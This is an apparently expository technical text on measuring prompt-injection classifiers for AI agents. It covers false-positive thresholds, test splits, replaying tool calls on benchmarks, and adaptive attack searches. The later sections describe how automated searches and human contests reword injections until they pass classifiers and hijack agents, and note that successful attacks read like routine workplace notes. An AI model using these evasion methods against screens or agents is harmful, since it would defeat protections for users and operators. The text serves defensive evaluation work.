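False alarms matter less if the agent can carry on after a block. Anthropic reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at one customer, Gusto, included at least one blocked action. If every block were a mistake and errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.4% would produce that figure with about 26 checked actions per session. That would be a serious problem if each block ended the session, but in auto mode the agent usually needs only one retry after a false alarm.

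### Choosing the threshold on harmless data

A team can set a threshold for a chosen false-positive rate using only harmless examples. The team runs the classifier on them and sorts the scores. With 10,000 examples and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 101st highest score, so 100 examples score above it unless some scores are tied.

The harmless outputs used to set the threshold should not come from the training data. A classifier tends to give lower scores to harmless texts it has already seen, so the threshold would be too low for new texts. The final test should not include them either, because it would then measure the false-positive rate on the same data that set the threshold.

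The harmless examples used to set the threshold also need to come from the agent's own tools. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for three classifiers so that each flagged 1% of 399 harmless standalone prompts, then applied the same thresholds to 778 harmless emails and tables. ProtectAI v2 flagged 39.7% of them, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model 14.5% and the smaller one 2.7%.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Beyond AUROC* with jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal computations. They set thresholds to give a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from a curated collection. On prompts from real users, one detector's false-positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model it was reading. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the rate back to about 5%, but the detector's average detection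 rate on Llama 2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, which shows that much of its apparent success had come from a threshold that was too low.

### How many harmless examples a low rate needs

If a classifier raises no false alarms on *n* independent harmless outputs, its false-positive rate may still be above zero, with a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*. This is because a classifier with false-positive rate *f* has a (1 − *f*)ⁿ chance of raising no alarms, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 harmless outputs without an alarm, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

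Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, which is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to 0.9%. That bound is somewhat too low, because the 339 outputs came from only 97 tasks and outputs from the same task resemble each other. On 1,533 outputs from τ-bench, Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7%.

Setting a threshold takes more data than checking a bound, because the threshold depends on the few highest scores. With 10,000 harmless outputs and a target of 0.1%, only ten outputs lie above the threshold, and the 95% interval for a rate based on ten alarms runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Liu's thresholds for a 1% rate on AgentDojo depended on about six outputs. For a prompted Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models tested, a few harmless outputs scored so high that the 95% interval for its detection rate ran from 27% to 75%.

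A small error in setting the threshold can greatly affect how many attacks a classifier detects. In one case from Tehabsim and colleagues, lowering the threshold raised the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% but increased detection of one family of jailbreaks from 11% to 100%, because nearly all of those attacks had scored just below the original threshold.

### Reporting detection at a fixed low false-positive rate

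Developers often summarise a classifier's performance with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) argues for reporting the detection rate at a fixed low false-positive rate instead. AUC averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates, including those too high for any product.

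The two measures can rank classifiers differently. On the *PromptShield* test data, the first version of Prompt Guard had a higher AUC than PIGuard (0.874 against 0.765), but at a false-positive rate of 1% it detected fewer attacks (12.8% against 20.4%). At the default threshold of 0.5, Prompt Guard flagged 2.9% of harmless texts, which Jacob and colleagues considered too many for a real product. Reducing that rate to 1% required a threshold of 0.99988.

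They also trained their own classifier by adapting Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUC was 0.998, which suggests near-perfect performance, but its detection rate dropped sharply as the permitted false-positive rate decreased. The table applies the classifier's results to the earlier example of 100,000 outputs with 100 attacks. The last column assumes independent errors.

| False-positive rate | Attacks detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Harmless 30-output tasks stopped |
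|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% | 26% |
| 0.5% | 88 | 500 | 15% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 65 | 100 | 40% | 3% |
| 0.05% | 48 | 50 | 49% | 1.5% |

These detection rates are only illustrative for an agent, because the test data contained chat messages and application prompts but no tool calls. A version based on the much smaller DeBERTa encoder detected 43% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1% and 31% at 0.1%. It had no usable threshold for 0.05%.

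Jacob and colleagues chose their thresholds on the test data and acknowledge that they should have used the separate validation data. But their validation set had only about 1,000 examples, roughly half of them harmless. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 500 harmless examples would produce 0.5 false alarms on average, so setting a threshold for that rate on validation data would require a much larger set.

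### Combining a cheap check with a careful one

A second check can remove many false alarms. A fast first stage examines everything, and a slower second stage examines only what the first flagged. The system raises an alarm only if both stages flag the item, so its overall rates are

*d* = *d*₁ × *d*₂ and *f* = *f*₁ × *f*₂

Here *d*₁ and *f*₁ are the first stage's detection and false-positive rates. For the second stage, *d*₂ is the share of the attacks flagged by the first stage that it also flags, and *f*₂ is the share of the first stage's false alarms that it repeats. Neither share can exceed 1, so adding the second stage can't increase false alarms. It can't reduce misses either, because attacks the first stage misses never reach the second.

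Auto mode's action check works this way. Anthropic's figures imply that the second stage kept only about 5% of the first stage's false alarms and about 89% of its correct alarms on real overeager actions. If one in 1,000 checked actions were dangerous, about 1% of the first stage's alarms would be real, compared with 17% of the alarms left after both stages.

The first stage should have a low threshold, since the second can correct its false alarms but not its misses. A low threshold need not add much delay. Suppose the first stage is an encoder that takes 15 milliseconds and flags 10% of harmless outputs, and the second is a language model that takes 3 seconds. The average delay for a harmless output is then about 0.3 seconds.

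Google used a similar sequence in a 2026 search of the public web for injections. It first looked for pages that matched known phrases, but most of these were harmless, and many were articles about prompt injection. Google then used its Gemini model to classify the matches, and people reviewed the results. Google notes that the search may have missed injections with unusual wording, which neither later stage could recover.

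The safest approach is to measure the second stage on the items that the first has flagged. Testing each stage separately on the full data and multiplying the results works only if the stages make independent errors. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI tools for finding security weaknesses, warns that two prompts to the same model tend to fail on the same inputs. A second stage that always agreed with the first would only add delay. Stages that share a model don't always agree, though. Auto mode uses the same model for both, and its second stage reverses most of the first stage's false alarms after reasoning about them.

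### Weighing a missed attack against a stopped task

Let *M* be the cost of missing an attack and *S* the cost of stopping a harmless task. If an output has probability *p* of being an attack, letting it through has an expected cost of *pM*, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*S*. An alarm is worthwhile when

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *M*)

If a missed attack is 50 times as bad as a stopped task, the team should raise an alarm whenever *p* is above about 2%. The score threshold may need to differ from 0.02, because the classifier's score reflects the mix of examples in training. Suppose half the training examples were attacks, compared with one in 1,000 outputs in real use. Even if the scores were accurate probabilities for the training mix, a 2% chance of attack in real use would correspond to a score of about 0.95.

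Scores are often poor estimates of probability, so it is usually easier to compare the total harm from errors at several thresholds. In the *PromptShield* table, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means 35 missed attacks and 100 false alarms, while a rate of 1% means 5 missed attacks and 999 false alarms. If a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the lower rate is better, with total harm equal to about 450 false alarms instead of 1,050. If a missed attack is 100 times as harmful, the higher rate is better, at about 1,500 instead of 3,600.

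The harm from a missed attack depends on the agent as well as the attack, since an injection that the agent ignores usually does no damage. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the screen does with flagged text, so a screen that only adds a warning can use a much lower threshold than one that deletes the text.

The harm from missed attacks and false alarms also varies between tools, which is a good reason to give high-risk tools their own thresholds. If the calendar assistant wrongly creates an event, the user can delete it, but nobody can recall invoices sent to a stranger. The action check should therefore need less evidence to block an outgoing email than a new calendar entry. A screen on tool outputs acts before the agent chooses its next tool, but its threshold can still depend on whether the agent can send email.

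For the most dangerous actions, a fixed rule may be better than any threshold. Claude Code lets organisations add their own actions to the list that auto mode should never approve, even when a user asks for them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Each threshold needs its own harmless data, which is hardest to collect for tools that agents seldom use. If an assistant makes one payment a day, recording 300 payments takes about ten months, and even if none of them triggers a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be 1%. In the meantime, a team could combine data from similar tools. It could also set a low threshold and accept more false alarms, since a 5% false-alarm rate on one payment a day produces fewer than two a month.

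## Testing on data kept out of training

After training a classifier and setting its threshold, a team still has to test how well it works on text it has never seen. The usual test is a random split, in which the team sets aside part of its dataset, perhaps a tenth, and trains on the rest. This measures how well the classifier handles more examples of the same kind. But an email assistant will read messages from people who had nothing to do with the dataset, and some of them may use attacks it doesn't contain.

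### Why a random split overstates performance

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) used 5,441 generated prompts, most of them made by combining 12 task templates with 48 short documents and inserting an instruction. A DeBERTa encoder was trained and then tested on a random tenth of the training pool. The encoder classified every test prompt correctly in all three training runs. The test was easy, since 70% of its prompts shared their first 50 characters with a prompt in the training set.

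A second test used new documents and instructions, and 60% of its attacks belonged to three types missing from the training data: encoded text, instructions split across two variables, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with the 66% that would have resulted from labeling every prompt an attack.

The classifier caught all 323 newly worded attacks of the types it had trained on, but only 18% of the 300 encoded attacks, a type it had not trained on. It also flagged about a fifth of the harmless instructions inside documents, such as a request to correct a due date. Neither problem showed up in the random split.

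Akhi then added 24 encoded and split attacks to the training data. On a test limited to those two types and harmless prompts, accuracy rose from 67% to 96.5%. But the classifier had learned to treat the format as an attack. On a further set of prompts with unfamiliar encodings, it caught 96% of the attacks, up from 23%, but the share of harmless encoded prompts it let through fell from 92% to 9%. A test without harmless encoded text would have shown only the improvement. A test set therefore needs harmless examples in the same form as each attack technique it includes.

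### Splitting by technique and by date

The minimum precaution, as with variants of one incident, is to keep near-duplicates on the same side of the split between training and test data. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) group texts that come from the same original prompt or overlap by roughly 80% or more. They run the test once with a random split and once with the groups kept together. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the duplicates raised the random-split score.

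A split by technique goes further and keeps whole kinds of attack out of training. How hard this makes the test depends on how much the kinds differ. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a classifier on four families of attack that try to extract an application's hidden instructions, leaving each family out of training in turn. The classifier still caught 99.98% of attacks on average and raised no false alarms. All four families have the same goal, so the classifier may have learned most of what it needed for the fourth from the other three.

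The text around an attack also affects how well a classifier detects it. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tests a classifier for injections that take effect when a trigger appears. Its attacks combine parts from five lists, with 30% of each list reserved for the test. The classifier achieved an AUC of 0.9999 on the bare attack text. On the same kind of attack inside real business emails, AUC fell to 0.977, and the classifier caught 88% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 4.7%.

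In a split by date, the team trains on everything before a cutoff and tests on everything after it. The 2026 review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* argues that any claim about future performance requires this split. A random split lets the classifier train on attacks that appeared after the ones it is tested on, which is impossible for a classifier in use.

In malware research, *AsmRAG* (2026) divides its test programs into four periods by the date each was first seen. The scores of all three classifiers fell from each period to the next. The largest drop was in F1, which combines the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are real. It fell from 0.948 in the first period to 0.905 in the last, about a year later.

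The injections in the web pages that Chen and colleagues collected from production traffic are dated, so they can be split by date. The researchers had seen 481 combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal by the end of 2025, and 614 by September 2026. A new combination may only be an old technique in a new position, though. Role manipulation, in which the attacker gives the agent a new identity, grew from 21% of distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 35% in the third quarter of 2026. For jailbreaks, *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) provides ten months of dated prompts.

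### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Datasets also differ in ways unrelated to attacks, such as formatting and subject. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, first published February 2026) measures how much classifiers rely on these differences. It uses 18 public datasets with about 105,000 examples of jailbreaks, harmful requests, injections and harmless text.

Fomin merged two very similar datasets, trained a linear classifier on a language model's activations using all the datasets except one, and tested it on the one left out. Repeating this for every dataset gave an AUC of 0.912 with activations from Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.996 when every dataset contributed to both training and testing. The chance that a randomly chosen harmless text scored higher than a randomly chosen attack therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. With three other language models, AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

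Six of the datasets came with an official test set, which allows a comparison of accuracy on each:

| Dataset | Accuracy after training on the same dataset | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (ordinary business email) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
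| deepset (injections) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Enron row is especially relevant to an email assistant. Those emails are all harmless, so every error is a false positive. The false-positive rate was 0.8% when the classifier had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it hadn't. A team should therefore keep some sources of harmless text out of training, as well as some sources of attacks.

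One likely reason for the drop is that a classifier can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the attack. A separate classifier using the same activations identified which dataset a text came from with 89% accuracy. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so recognising one of these datasets is enough to predict the label. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds. Fomin found 14 features that depended heavily on particular datasets, but removing them hardly changed the results.

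Part of the fall in AUC may come from pooling scores from many separately trained classifiers, since a score of 0.3 can mean different things in each. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. But a product has to choose its threshold before it sees new text, so this variation would cause errors in practice too.

Another result suggests that collecting more datasets may not be enough to cover injections. When Fomin left out one injection dataset at a time, so that the classifier could still train on the other two, average accuracy on the omitted dataset was 62.3%. Leaving out all three at once lowered the average only to 61.6%, so the classifier had apparently learned little from the other two that carried over to the third. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources changed overall accuracy by less than two percentage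 points in either direction.

The February abstract also reports that three existing defences detected only 7–37% of indirect attacks on agents. These were injections in material such as emails, tables and code:

| Defence | Detection rate | False-positive rate on harmless datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard, Meta's filter for harmful content | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with a prompt | 7.1% | 4.4% |
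| Fomin's activation classifier | 66.7% | 6.8% |

The activation classifier looks far better than Prompt Guard 2 in the table, but it also raises many more false alarms. At Prompt Guard 2's false-positive rate of 0.4%, it caught 20.5% of the injections, fewer than Prompt Guard 2 did. It kept a large lead over the other two when matched to their false-positive rates.

The 7% figure is weak evidence about language models in general. In a smaller test with four different prompts, the same Llama model caught between 11% and 93% of injections, with false-positive rates from 0.5% to 18.9%. With a prompt that included three worked examples, it caught 46% at a false-positive rate of 3.5%.

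### Replaying an agent's tool calls

Leaving datasets out of training requires retraining the classifier, which a team can't do with one it downloads. A study by Liu, published in October 2026, tests fifteen downloadable classifiers on the tool outputs an agent would read.

The tool outputs come from AgentDojo and τ-bench, which has 675 simulated customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. Both benchmarks supply the tool calls that solve each task. Liu's program runs those calls in the simulated environment and records what the tools return. This produced 339 outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench, all harmless because the environments contain no planted attacks. The method needs no language model, so it costs little to run and gives the same outputs each time.

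The program then puts an attack everywhere that AgentDojo lets an attacker write, and runs the same calls again. It labels an output "injected" if it differs from the one in the clean run, and harmless otherwise. In the calendar example, the call that lists Thursday's events would return a different description for the stranger's event, so that output would be labeled injected. A call that looks up a colleague's phone number would return the same text as before.

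Liu first tried the seemingly simpler method of searching each output for the attack text. AgentDojo adds line breaks and special characters when it formats an output, so the search always missed one of the attack templates and labelled every output containing it as harmless. Any classifier that caught those attacks would have seemed to be raising false alarms.

τ-bench has no attacks of its own. Liu therefore added instructions from InjecAgent, a third benchmark, to the names of products in the shop's catalogue, which a marketplace seller might be able to edit. InjecAgent supplies 62 attacks by authors who worked on neither AgentDojo nor BIPIA. The final test set, BIPIA, involves no tool calls. Liu inserted each instruction at the start, middle or end of the text.

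### How fifteen classifiers performed

The table shows six of the fifteen classifiers, plus a general model with a prompt. Detection rates are given at a 1% false-positive rate on each test set. The last two columns give false-positive rates on clean runs at the default threshold.

| Classifier | Detection, BIPIA | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench |
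|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with a prompt | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% | Not reported | 5.4% |

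A team that chose its classifier by BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which misses nearly all the attacks on AgentDojo. Prismor might seem adequate on AgentDojo, but it misses most of the attacks on τ-bench.

Liu measured how well the rankings agree using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of classifier pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

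| Rankings compared | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, BIPIA and AgentDojo | 0.01 | About 50% |
| Detection, AgentDojo and τ-bench | 0.28 | About 64% |
| Detection, BIPIA and τ-bench | 0.31 | About 65% |
| False positives, AgentDojo and τ-bench | 0.67 | About 83% |

Only the last correlation is statistically significant. With fifteen classifiers, the data can't rule out a moderate relationship between the detection rankings, but a team shouldn't rely on one. False-positive rates are more predictable from one set of tool outputs to another, but rates on ordinary text don't predict rates on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, compared with 30% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 67% of τ-bench's.

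The AgentDojo detection rates are less certain than they look. Its 585 harmless outputs appear to be 195 outputs that each occur three times, once for each attack template, because the attack doesn't change them. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate therefore depends on only about two distinct outputs. Noise in that threshold could by itself weaken the correlations with the other benchmarks, but it is unlikely to explain a gap as large as PIGuard's.

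Liu also chose a separate threshold for each test set, using the same harmless outputs that appear in the test. This favours the classifiers. When Biswas carried fixed thresholds over to other datasets, the miss rate ranged from 1% to 97%. The missed attacks had average scores of about 0.01 or less, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught few of them.

### What the classifiers had trained on

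Two of the classifiers have enough public training data to check for overlap. PIGuard's data includes 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and Liu used only the test half for the main results. PIGuard's data contains none of those test attacks, but it does contain 31% of BIPIA's clean emails, and both halves of the attacks come from the same generator. PIGuard's score of 95.1% is therefore close to what a random split would measure.

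PIGuard's training data also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts with a generic task sentence, not inside tool outputs. When the attacks appeared in τ-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. Training on an attack's wording didn't seem to help when the surrounding text was new. However, with only nine attacks outside the training data, the comparison could easily miss a modest benefit.

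The Horizon-Labs classifier was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu searched the five relevant data sources and found none of the attacks from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent. The classifier still had the highest detection rate on both agent benchmarks. Liu concludes that a classifier works on inputs with the same form as its training inputs, whether or not it has seen the particular attacks.

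The evidence for this is suggestive but comes from few classifiers, which also differ in their base models and other training data. Prompt Guard 2 and Prismor do fairly well on AgentDojo, although neither has agent inputs in its listed training data. Liu suggests they do well because AgentDojo's attacks address the model openly, as attacks in chat prompts do. The search also covered only exact copies, so it could have missed paraphrases of the test attacks.

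### Format and the goal of the attack

Formatting affects false positives much more than it affects useful detection. Removing markup such as tables and badges from the description pages of software projects cut PIGuard's false-positive rate on them from 24.6% to 5.6%. Removing field names from AgentDojo's outputs reduced false positives by two thirds at the default threshold, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, it raised PIGuard's detection rate only from 2.1% to 3.0%.

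The same web page can also reach an agent in several formats, so a test should use the format that the agent reads. Chen and colleagues tested classifiers on each page as HTML, as Markdown (a simplified text format) and as an accessibility tree, the outline that browsers provide for screen readers. Their own small classifier flagged 1.4% of harmless pages in HTML and 7.4% in Markdown. The open model GPT-OSS 20B caught 74% of attacks in its best format and 88% when an alarm in any of the three formats counted, though counting this way would also add false alarms.

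An average detection rate can also hide a classifier's failure on one kind of attack goal. In Liu's breakdown of BIPIA, every classifier except PIGuard missed most injections that contained an unrelated task. Results on other goals varied by classifier. Sheltron caught 87% of the injections that changed the answer to the user's task, but only 16% of one group of attacks involving code. A prompted Qwen model caught 61% of that group, but only 1% of the injections that changed the answer. Liu asked it about actions and unrequested tasks, and didn't test another wording of the prompt.

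One can reasonably object to counting all of these as misses. Biswas dropped several BIPIA categories, such as instructions to recommend a book or summarise a report, on the grounds that a classifier is arguably right to let harmless tasks through. But an assistant that recommends a book because a stranger told it to in an email might also forward an invoice. A team should decide which goals count as attacks before it runs the test, and report the results for each goal separately.

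### Limits of the replay study

Both agent benchmarks are simulations with tidy records. Real tools return long documents and messy web pages, so the false-positive rates could be quite different. The replay also follows the correct path through every task. A real agent sometimes opens the wrong file or reads more than it needs to, and this test doesn't run the classifier on the outputs of those extra steps.

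Liu chose the attacks for τ-bench and where to put them. Putting them in product reviews or seller messages might have favoured different classifiers. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so the detection rates are best read as upper bounds on performance against an attacker who adapts to the classifier. The study also leaves out commercial products.

Benchmarks contain errors. A US government version of AgentDojo, *agentdojo inspect*, fixes bugs in the tasks, removes some low-quality ones and adds attacks that steal large amounts of data. Results from different versions may not be comparable, so a report should name the version it used.

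### A test a team can repeat on its own agent

The replay method works for any agent whose tools can run in a test account. For the calendar assistant, the procedure could be:

1. Choose tasks that users often give the assistant, and have someone record the correct tool calls for each. Fill a test account with invented events and emails, including ordinary requests between colleagues. A copy of a real mailbox would be more realistic, but someone would have to check it for real injections.

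2. Run the calls twice without any attack and save the outputs as harmless examples. Some fields will differ between the two runs, such as timestamps and message numbers. Fix their values or ignore them in later comparisons, or every output will appear to contain an injection.

3. List the fields that a stranger can write in, such as event descriptions, email bodies and attachment names. Insert attacks there, including some from a source that contributed nothing to the training data, some that use techniques missing from it, and some more recent than anything in it. Include all three goals: a harmful action, an unrelated task and a changed answer.

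4. Run the same calls again and label the outputs that changed as injected. Read a sample of them, because a tool that shortens long text may have cut off the instruction and left only a harmless fragment. Count each unchanged output once, however many attacks the test includes.

5. Set the threshold on harmless outputs from a separate group of tasks, then leave it alone. Report the false-positive rate, the share of harmless tasks stopped, and the detection rate for each source, technique, period and goal. Give the number of examples beside each rate. If a classifier catches 40 of 50 independent attacks, the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%, and fifty versions of one template provide much less evidence than that.

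6. Search the training data for the test attacks and for the documents around them, including close paraphrases. If the training data isn't public, use attacks written after the classifier's release. Liu applied the same reasoning to the Llama model in the study, whose training data ended six months before AgentDojo appeared.

7. Keep some tasks and attacks unused for the final test. Once the team has changed the classifier in response to a result, that test set has influenced the training and will overstate performance from then on. Repeat the test whenever a tool's output format changes.

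The recorded calls can also test an action check. Each correct call, paired with the user's request, is a harmless example. To make the attack examples, someone has to write out the calls that would achieve each attacker's goal, such as forwarding the invoices, and pair each call with a request that doesn't authorise it. Some of these calls should also appear with requests that do authorise them, as in the training data.

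## Testing against attackers who adapt to the classifier

All the attacks in the tests described so far were fixed before the test began. In real use, an attacker whose calendar invitation fails can reword it and send another. An adaptive test therefore includes a person or program that tries an attack and revises it based on the result.

Researchers learned from image classifiers that defences need to be tested against attackers who adapt. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that top conferences regularly published defences, and variants of known attacks then broke them. A developer's own adaptive test can also be too weak. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoDojo* that a 2020 study broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tested them against adaptive attackers.

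One of the earliest such studies on agents was *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025). It tested eight defences against four variants of one attack. According to Ma and colleagues, the attack's success rates were fairly consistently high. The attack needed the agent's weights, so it couldn't be used to test closed models.

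### What the attacker may see and spend

Among black-box attackers, Nasr and colleagues separate those who see scores from those who see only the output:

| Access | What the attacker sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights and internal computations | A classifier that anyone can download |
| Black-box with scores | The score for each attempt | A service that returns its classifier's scores |
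| Black-box, output only | The final answer or action | An assistant that is open to the public |

A defended agent contains at least two models, the classifier and the agent's own model, and an attacker may have different access to each. If a calendar assistant used PIGuard, an attacker could download PIGuard's weights but might see only what the assistant does. A test report should therefore state the attacker's access to the classifier and to the agent separately.

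An evaluation should state what the attacker knows about the defence. Nasr and colleagues tested how much this knowledge helps against MELON. This defence runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs. Against one agent, their search found a successful attack in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, and in 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

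White-box access doesn't always lead to the best attacks. The usual white-box method, GCG, uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap in, and Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks still unreliable on text. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr used AgentDojo to compare GCG with a search that only queries the agent (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). Ma and colleagues report that the search did better.

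An attacker's budget is the number of attempts and the amount of computation allowed. GCG makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce about 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues stop their main search after 800 queries. They argue against any artificial limit on computation, because they want to know whether an attacker can break a defence at all. In their view, a defence isn't secure if a cluster of graphics cards can break it in 24 hours.

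"Attempt" also needs a definition. In the search by Ma and colleagues, one iteration tries a single text against every user request that would lead the agent to read it, which can take about 20 agent runs. Their standard budget of six iterations can therefore take more than 100 runs.

### The search loop and the rule for success

Most adaptive attacks repeat four steps, which Nasr and colleagues call propose, score, select and update. For the calendar assistant, a language model might propose eight versions of the stranger's invitation. The test program would run each one through the classifier and the agent, score the results and select the most promising versions. It would then update the prompt with those versions and their results, and the language model would propose eight more.

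Scoring is the hardest step to design. If the score is only success or failure, all failed attempts score the same, so the search cannot favor those that came close. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10 based on the agent's response.

An attack should count as a success only if it passes the classifier and also makes the agent act. For an attack *a* with goal *g*, a classifier score *s*(*a*) and a threshold *t*,

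success(*a*) = 1 if *s*(*a*) < *t* and the agent carries out *g*, and 0 otherwise.

Meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet, because changes that make a text look harmless can also make the agent ignore it. Ma and colleagues saw this when they gave their attacker more information about PIGuard, including its scores and the reason each attempt had failed. The attack success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, largely because the attacker concentrated on passing PIGuard and wrote texts that no longer influenced the agent. A test that measured only how many texts passed PIGuard could have recorded this as a stronger attack.

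A program should judge whether an attack succeeded by checking what the agent did. Hofer and colleagues chose AgentDojo partly because it inspects the state of the simulated environment, so an agent that merely describes a tool call doesn't count as hijacked. A search for attacks may exploit a looser check. One attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which was not evidence of how well the defence worked. The researchers read every apparently successful attack by hand to exclude such cases.

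The classifier and its threshold have to stay fixed during the search, and the report should give the false-positive rate at that threshold.

### Twelve defences against four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues released their study in October 2025 and published it at USENIX Security in 2026. They attacked twelve defences, including four classifiers. The others added warnings to the prompt, retrained the model or, like MELON and DataSentinel, relied on something the attacker supposedly didn't know. The attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning (training a language model to write better attacks), search with a language model that hadn't been trained to write attacks, or people writing attacks by hand. The researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work against each defence, so the results don't rank the defences. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most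 of the defences, though most of the developers had reported rates near zero.

The test used 80 pairs of a user task and an attacker goal from AgentDojo. The search had access to the classifier's score and to whether the classifier had raised an alarm. The table shows results for two of the four agents. The static attack is AgentDojo's standard template, and the median includes only successful searches.

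| Classifier | Static, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static, GPT-5 Mini | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a classifier, so a static test would have made all four classifiers look perfect. The 81% for Protect AI and the 75% without a classifier cover slightly different sets of goals, because Protect AI sometimes deleted the secret that the attacker wanted to steal, and the researchers excluded the goals this made impossible.

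PIGuard did best, at 71%, although with 80 pairs the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 80%. It also blocked a lot of ordinary work. With no attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of AgentDojo's tasks behind PIGuard and 74% without a classifier. PIGuard might resist fewer attacks at a threshold that blocked less ordinary work.

DataSentinel did no better, even though its developers had trained it against an attacker that searches for ways to evade it. Nasr and colleagues trained a language model to write attacks in plain English instead of gibberish, and it evaded DataSentinel in every case they tried. Training against one kind of search apparently gives little protection against another.

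Nasr and colleagues recruited human attackers through a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but didn't know whether it had a defence. The automated search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and people attempted, while at least one person succeeded in every one of them.

The comparison favours people because hundreds of them could try each scenario, while the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search. A skilled individual and an automated search may therefore be about equally strong. A team that can't hold a contest could get some of the same benefit by running the search several times from different starting points.

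Success rates calculated per submission can be misleading in contest data. In the Prompt Guard challenge, submissions against five of the six agents succeeded more often with the classifier than without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% succeeded with the classifier and 9.3% without it. There is no obvious way for Prompt Guard to help an attacker, so the difference may come from repeat submissions. The contest rewarded short attacks, so people who had found one that worked kept submitting shorter versions of it, and the number of these submissions could easily differ between challenges.

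### Why successful attacks look harmless on their own

According to Nasr and colleagues, many of the successful texts read like routine workplace notes about a policy or a required step, with nothing obviously harmful and no open attempt to override the user. A classifier that processes such a note out of context can't flag it without also flagging many genuine ones, which would raise false-positive rates that were already too high for some of these products.

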